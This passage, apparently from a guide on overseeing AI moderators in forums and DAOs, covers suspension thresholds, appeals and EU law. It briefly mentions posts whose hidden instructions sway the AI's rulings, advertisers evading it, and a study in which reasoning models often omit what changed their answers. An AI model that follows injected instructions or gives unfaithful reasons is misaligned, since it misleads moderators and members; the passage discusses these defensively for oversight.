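| Publish | The numbers of posts, flags and overturned flags, what the samples and tests found, and any change to or suspension of the AI |

A forum can check how the AI's advice affects moderators' judgment by recording each moderator's verdict before and after she sees it. Suppose moderators switch to the AI's side 30 times in a month, and a second moderator who sees neither verdict agrees with the first one in 20 of those cases. The advice is then making moderators' decisions worse, and the forum should stop showing it.

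The log will contain deleted posts and the names of the people who wrote them, so only moderators should see all of it. If the published figures show that moderators approved 95% of the AI's flags, either the AI is very accurate or the moderators are approving flags without checking them. Publishing how many seeded errors the moderators caught lets members tell which.

### Who can suspend the AI

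Any one moderator should be able to suspend the AI immediately, but restarting it should take two. A needless suspension would do the example forum little harm, since the eight moderators would have about 67 posts a day to read, or roughly eight minutes' work each. Leaving a faulty AI running could do members much more harm, especially if it hides posts until somebody reviews them.

Moderators are less likely to argue about whether a problem is serious enough if they agree on the signals beforehand. These thresholds would suit the example forum:

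| Signal | Normal | Suspend the AI at |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in a week | About 37 | More than 60 or fewer than 18 |
| Flags that moderators overturn in a month | 60% | More than 70% |
| Changed verdicts in the monthly test of 100 cases | About 3 | 8 or more |
| Posts whose hidden instructions changed a ruling | None | 1 |

The lower limit on flags matters because if the AI stops working, reviewers could mistake the lack of flags for a quiet week. The upper limit may need adjusting when the forum is unusually busy.

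Members need some power too, because the AI saves the moderators time but its mistakes harm members. The forum could let any 20 members force a suspension until the moderators publicly answer their complaint.

The off switch has to work without the AI's cooperation, for example by removing the bot's access to the site. If the AI acts without review, as it might when tagging posts, an ordinary program should count its actions and cut it off, since there may be no one watching.

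### Keeping moderators' skill

Suspending the AI works only if the moderators can still do the job without it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which regular use of AI appeared to make doctors worse at performing endoscopies without it. Moderators could lose skill similarly. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, human moderators on large platforms now mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data. A new moderator who starts with such work might never learn what an ordinary post looks like.

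Each of the forum's moderators judges 25 unflagged posts every month, which provides some practice. New moderators could also spend their first month reading posts without the AI. And since a prompt can't replace discussion among moderators about what a rule means, they could meet once a month to go over a few posts they disagreed on.

Every few months, the moderators could also work for a full week without AI advice. They would have about 460 posts to read, which would take each of them roughly an hour. If the AI judges the same posts in the background, the moderators can compare its verdicts with theirs afterwards. They would expect to find about four missed breaches, several times as many as in a random check of 100 posts, and they would learn whether they can still manage without the AI.

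### Publishing the prompt

Publishing the prompt lets members check the AI's instructions but also helps advertisers get around them. In Cai and colleagues' test, knowing the exact prompt raised evaders' success rate by about ten percentage points. If publishing the prompt had the same effect in a community where ten advertisers a month rewrote their posts to get past the AI, about one more advertisement would get through each month.

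That seems a minor drawback, and secrecy might not last anyway. A determined advertiser can post variations until one stays up, and a moderator who leaves on bad terms can leak the prompt.

The forum should publish the prompt, the model and the suspension thresholds so that members can see how it interprets its rules, but it should keep secret the test cases, the seeded posts and which posts it will sample. An advertiser who has studied the prompt then still can't tell whether a moderator will read her post. If a DAO shows its prompt only to elected reviewers, they should be able to suspend the AI and publish their reasons.

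## Appeal and redress

Some of the AI's mistakes will get past the moderators, and the members they affect need a way to have them put right. Take Dana, who joined the example forum last week and linked to her free tutorial on cleaning radio dials. The post disappears. She needs five things, in this order:

1. Notice. Someone tells her that the post is gone. Otherwise she may think that nobody was interested.
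2. Reasons. She learns which rule the post broke, which words broke it and whether an AI was involved.
3. A way to answer. She can explain that the tutorial is free and that her site sells nothing.
4. A fresh decision. Someone who took no part in the first decision, and has the power to reverse it, looks at the case again.
5. Repair. The post returns to the top of the forum, not to its old place under a week of newer posts, and the removal comes off her record.

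Each step depends on the ones before it. Without reasons, for example, Dana would not know that the price of the tutorial matters. A member who reported a post needs the same steps when moderators leave it up, because if only authors can appeal, appeals can correct wrongful removals but not wrongful decisions to keep a post.

### Asking the same model again

The simplest appeal is a button that sends the post back to the AI. If the model returns "remove" 60% of the time for a post like Dana's, a second run will restore it 40% of the time, whether or not it broke the rule. Members who appeal repeatedly are more likely to succeed, and one who can press the button five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one "keep" (1 − 0.6⁵).

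If the model consistently misreads newcomers' posts and returns "remove" 99% of the time, an appeal button that reruns the same model will uphold 99% of those mistakes. Using a different model is a somewhat better check, but models often make the same errors.

Showing the AI a member's reply doesn't make it a reliable judge of her appeal. False claims can sway models, so the AI may change its verdict only because she wrote confidently. It can collect the post, the rule and her reply for whoever hears the appeal, but a person should decide.

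### Reasons written by an AI

An AI can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its ruling. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models now have successors, which may mention such influences more often, but a forum can't assume that they do.

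Moderators can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the AI removed Dana's post because "the link leads to the member's own site", they can link to someone else's site instead and give the AI both versions several times. If it removes the new version just as often, something else was probably enough to cause the removal, perhaps the opening words "Hi, first post here". A person who makes the final decision should write the reasons herself.

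### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, makes several of these steps compulsory for services that host what users post. Under Article 17, a hosting provider must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The provider must set out the facts, the rule and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any automation used to find the post or decide the case.

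The provider has to send the statement by the time the restriction starts. It doesn't have to send one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive high-volume advertising. The advertising exception doesn't cover Dana's single link, which is neither deceptive nor high-volume.

Article 20 requires an online platform, meaning a host that also makes users' posts available to the public, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Both the author of a post and people who reported it can complain. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". This limit applies only to complaints, so an AI can still make the first decision alone.

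Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. It can't impose a binding settlement. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and the user pays little or nothing either way. The user can also go to court.

Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from Article 17. If the example forum counts as a hosting provider, it must give Dana its reasons, but it doesn't have to offer a complaints system or access to an outside body.

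It is less certain whether the forum counts. The DSA uses an older definition that covers services "normally provided for remuneration". A forum funded by advertising can meet this definition, but one that its founder pays for herself may not. The forum also needs a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there.

Reddit hosts subreddits and is far too big for the exemption. But the DSA defines content moderation as something providers do, and terms and conditions as the clauses of the contract between provider and user. Lawyers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Reddit has restricted anything when a volunteer removes a post under a rule that volunteers wrote. Rules Hub strengthens the argument that Reddit has, because its own tool then assesses the post.

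It may be hard to identify a provider for a DAO. The company that hosts its discussion forum could be one. But if a smart contract does not pay a grant because a vote failed, nobody has restricted the applicant's posts, so these articles would not help her.

### Privacy law and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to small organisations too. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

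Removing a post about radio dials is probably not serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but expulsion from a housing cooperative could be, and so could losing a DAO grant that pays someone's rent. Article 22 may still apply when a moderator signs off on the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score was itself a decision when lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply when a moderator approves almost every automated flag, though that would extend the judgment well beyond lending.

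The GDPR may apply to volunteers. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that this exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data on the open internet. In 2018 the court also held that the administrator of a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data. Moderators who run their own bot on members' posts may share responsibility in the same way. A member wronged by a DAO that has no company or foundation behind it may not know whom to hold responsible.

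The EU's AI Act treats systems that help judges apply the law to facts as high-risk. Annex III includes systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). The duties for high-risk systems include record-keeping and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. They will apply to private systems already in use by then only if the design later changes significantly. A company that launches an AI arbitrator in 2026 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and lawyers may argue over whether a new model counts as a significant change.

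The Act's preamble limits the category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, as binding arbitration awards do. A ruling that Ben must credit Ana for three steps in a radio guide probably has no legal effects, but a DAO's ruling on who gets locked tokens is a harder case. The Act also exempts people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity from the duties it places on users. This exemption might cover a volunteer moderator, though moderating 5,000 people is not obviously personal. A cooperative with paid staff would have trouble relying on it.

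The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, should clarify some of this. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement alone doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category under the draft. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, describes exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and for preparatory tasks, which the Commission wants interpreted narrowly. Indexing the documents in a dispute would probably qualify for an exemption, but listing the possible readings of a rule and who wins under each might not.

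Some lawyers think the Act already goes too far. *Clashing Frameworks*, a journal article, argues that the Act's rigid requirements fit badly with parties' freedom to design their own procedure, and proposes exempting commercial arbitration fully or partly. The argument is stronger for two companies that negotiated their contract than for a forum member who had no say in choosing the arbitrator.

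Consumer law has a simpler safeguard. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2013/11/EU* (2025) covers disputes between consumers and traders. According to *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution*, if a procedure uses automated means, either party can have a human review it. Ana and Ben couldn't rely on this because neither bought anything from the other, but a forum could add the same right to its own rules in one sentence.

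### LaPaglia v. Valve

A member may suspect that an AI made a decision that a person was supposed to make. *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the first court case to raise this suspicion about an arbitration award, ended without resolving it. John LaPaglia had brought antitrust and warranty claims against Valve, which owns the games store Steam. The American Arbitration Association had not yet launched its AI service, and it handled the case as an ordinary arbitration with a human arbitrator.

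According to Esports Legal News (2025), the arbitrator said at the December 2024 hearing that he wanted to decide quickly because he had a trip to the Galápagos coming up. The parties filed their last briefs on 23 December. He ruled for Valve on 7 January, the day he was due to leave.

In April 2025 LaPaglia's lawyer asked a federal court in California to set the award aside (Morrow, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, 2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes both sides' arguments. LaPaglia argued that the parties had agreed to a neutral arbitrator who would give written reasons, and that an arbitrator who hands the decision to an AI exceeds his powers, just as if he had handed it to another person. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*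 mentions a second complaint, that the arbitrator had consolidated claims without consent.

As evidence of AI use, LaPaglia pointed to uncited statements about matters that he said neither side had raised, such as horror content on the games platform Roblox and a partnership between Sony and Microsoft. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT's answer was that the paragraph's style suggested an AI.

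Valve replied that the clerk's question was the only evidence offered. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for citing cases that an AI had made up. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 judgment that, according to Valve, does not contain it.

On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the case because the amount in dispute did not exceed $75,000, the threshold for a federal court to hear it. She did not rule on the use of AI, so the case did not settle whether AI authorship alone is enough to set an award aside. While the case was pending, Reynolds noted in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that no US court had decided that question.

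ChatGPT's opinion on whether AI wrote a ruling is poor evidence, because language models can't reliably recognise AI-written text. The uncited statements in the ruling are a better ground for complaint. If they were outside the record, relying on them was unfair even if the arbitrator wrote the whole ruling himself, because neither side had a chance to answer them. A community should therefore let members appeal on the ground that a ruling relies on something outside the record, without making them prove who wrote the ruling. A log of what the AI did would settle most arguments about authorship.

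### Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee

Final appeals on the English Wikipedia go to the Arbitration Committee, a human panel that the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales set up in December 2003. Wales at first appointed its members after advisory elections, but editors now elect them. The committee had 15 members in October 2025 and has decided several hundred cases.

*Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (2009), by the law professors David Hoffman and Salil Mehra, found that Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee judges how editors behaved and stays out of arguments about what an article should contain. A forum's appeal panel could have a similar limit, deciding only whether moderators correctly applied the rule that members adopted and sending complaints about the rule itself to the next vote.

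The committee can also change its own decisions. In 2009 it blocked all internet addresses belonging to the Church of Scientology, and in 2022 it lifted the block because there had been little recent disruption. But elections don't guarantee good arbitrators. One resigned in 2007 after lying about his qualifications, and another in 2009 after hiding his past editing.

Lack of time may be a bigger problem. Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist, found in 2017 that factors such as nationality and experience had little effect on the committee's decisions, but that time constraints affected those decisions much more than they affect rulings in ordinary courts. The example forum could elect a panel of three members who are not moderators. To keep the panel's workload small, a moderator who took no part in the original decision would hear each appeal first, and the panel would take only the cases still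 in dispute.

### Whether people find AI decisions fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people rated legal proceedings as fairer when led by a human judge than when led by an AI. The gap narrowed when the parties had a hearing before the AI or when its decision was easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people found the AI's proceedings no less fair. Their preference for human judges had more to do with accuracy and thoroughness than with whether the parties could be heard.

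Appeals made after the decision had less effect in another experiment. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several ways of contesting an automated moderation decision. None made people see the decision as fairer than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people objected to the particular decision, the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency. Restoring one post can't fix the last two problems.

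The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that a hearing works better than an appeal. Both also predate ChatGPT, and people may now have more settled views about AI. But they give the forum a reason to hear Dana before a lasting penalty takes effect, not only afterwards. The forum should judge its appeals by how many mistakes they correct, because a friendly hearing could satisfy members without correcting the mistakes.

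### The errors that nobody appeals

If the forum let its AI remove posts without review, it would lose 96 innocent posts a month along with 64 advertisements. In general,

errors that stand = E × (1 − a × s)

where E is the number of wrongful removals, a is the share of their authors who appeal and s is the share of those appeals that succeed. If one author in ten appeals and every appeal succeeds, moderators restore about 10 posts and about 86 errors stand. Ten reversals in 160 removals look like an error rate of 6%, but the true rate is 60%.

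The success rate of appeals can mislead in the opposite direction. If three of the 64 advertisers also appeal and lose, 10 of the 13 appeals (77%) succeed.

Appeals can also hide bias. Suppose that half of the 96 wrongly removed posts belong to newcomers, of whom 5% appeal, and half to established members, of whom 15% appeal. About seven of the ten successful appeals will come from established members, so the AI will seem to have wrongly removed more of their posts, even though it wrongly removed the same number from each group.

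Platforms above the DSA's size threshold must publish the number of complaints that led to a reversal and, separately, indicators of their automated tools' accuracy. A small forum can estimate its own tool's accuracy by having a moderator re-review 40 randomly chosen removals a month. On average she would find 24 mistakes, an error rate of 60%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out 6%.

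### Reopening every affected case

The 86 authors who didn't appeal have lost as much as the ten who did. If the same fault caused several of the removals, one successful appeal is enough to reveal it. Moderators who find a fault should therefore reopen every case it affected, without waiting for members to ask.

Dana's appeal might show that the AI treats any link to a member's own site as advertising, even if the site sells nothing. The log lists 480 posts that the AI has removed automatically over three months, and 120 of them contained such a link. Checking those 120 at three minutes each takes six hours, or 45 minutes for each moderator. If 100 turn out to be innocent, moderators can restore them all, while appeals at the usual rate would have restored about ten. Moderators should search the removed posts for these links rather than search the AI's rulings for mentions of them, because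 its stated reasons may be incomplete.

The fault determines which cases to reopen:

| Fault | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| A wrong line in the prompt | Every ruling made while the line was in force |
| A misread word in a rule | Every ruling that depended on that word, and any later ruling that used one of them as a precedent |
| A bias against newcomers | Every removal of a newcomer's post under that model and prompt |
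| A moderator who approved flags without reading them | Every flag she approved in that period |
| A wrongful suspension | Later penalties that took it into account, and any vote that the suspended member's vote could have changed |

When wrongful suspensions keep 12 members from voting on a motion, the forum should hold the vote again if the motion passed by nine votes, but an apology is enough if it passed by 200.

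When there are too many cases to check quickly, moderators can restore everything first. Restoring all 480 posts would bring back 192 advertisements along with 288 innocent posts, but advertisements in three-month-old threads do little harm. Restoring everything wouldn't be safe if the posts included links to malicious software.

Disputes between two members need more care, because reopening one takes something away from the member who won. Both members should be told about the fault and have a chance to respond. The forum could also set a six-month limit on reopening disputes, except where one side hid evidence. An amendment to a rule is not a fault, so it is no reason to reopen rulings that were correct under the old text.

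### Harm that can't be undone

Reversing a decision doesn't always undo the damage. If Dana's post announced a repair meeting on Saturday, restoring the post on Monday is no use to her. Blockchain payments are a more serious case because, once they go through, usually only the recipient can send the money back. The recovery of The DAO's money was an exception.

A DAO can reduce this risk with escrow, where a program holds the money for a fixed time before paying it out. If an AI helps decide who gets a disputed payment, the program could hold it for 14 days, during which the loser can appeal to an elected panel. The panel should be able to extend the hold once or send the money to either party, but not to anyone else, because that would give the panel control of the treasury. Honest winners have to wait for their money, and a loser may appeal only to delay payment. The DAO could discourage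 such appeals by requiring a small deposit from the loser, which the panel returns unless the appeal was in bad faith.

Compensation can cover mistakes that appeals during escrow don't catch. If a DAO settles 50 disputes a year worth $4,000 each and pays the wrong person in 5% of them, it misdirects about $10,000 of the $200,000 without appeals. If appeals during escrow catch 60% of those errors by value, a 2% charge on each disputed payment would cover the remaining $4,000. The DAO would need to check claims carefully, because two members could stage a dispute and share the compensation. A forum without money can offer less, but it can publish a correction as prominently as the original accusation, or pin a member's wrongly removed announcement to the top of the page for a week.

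If none of this satisfies a member, she can leave. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people can obtain a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, if an organisation processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. A forum can offer a simpler right by letting every member download her own posts, including removed ones. Suspended members need this right most, so the download has to work during a suspension, and moderators should hide removed posts rather than delete them while an appeal is possible.
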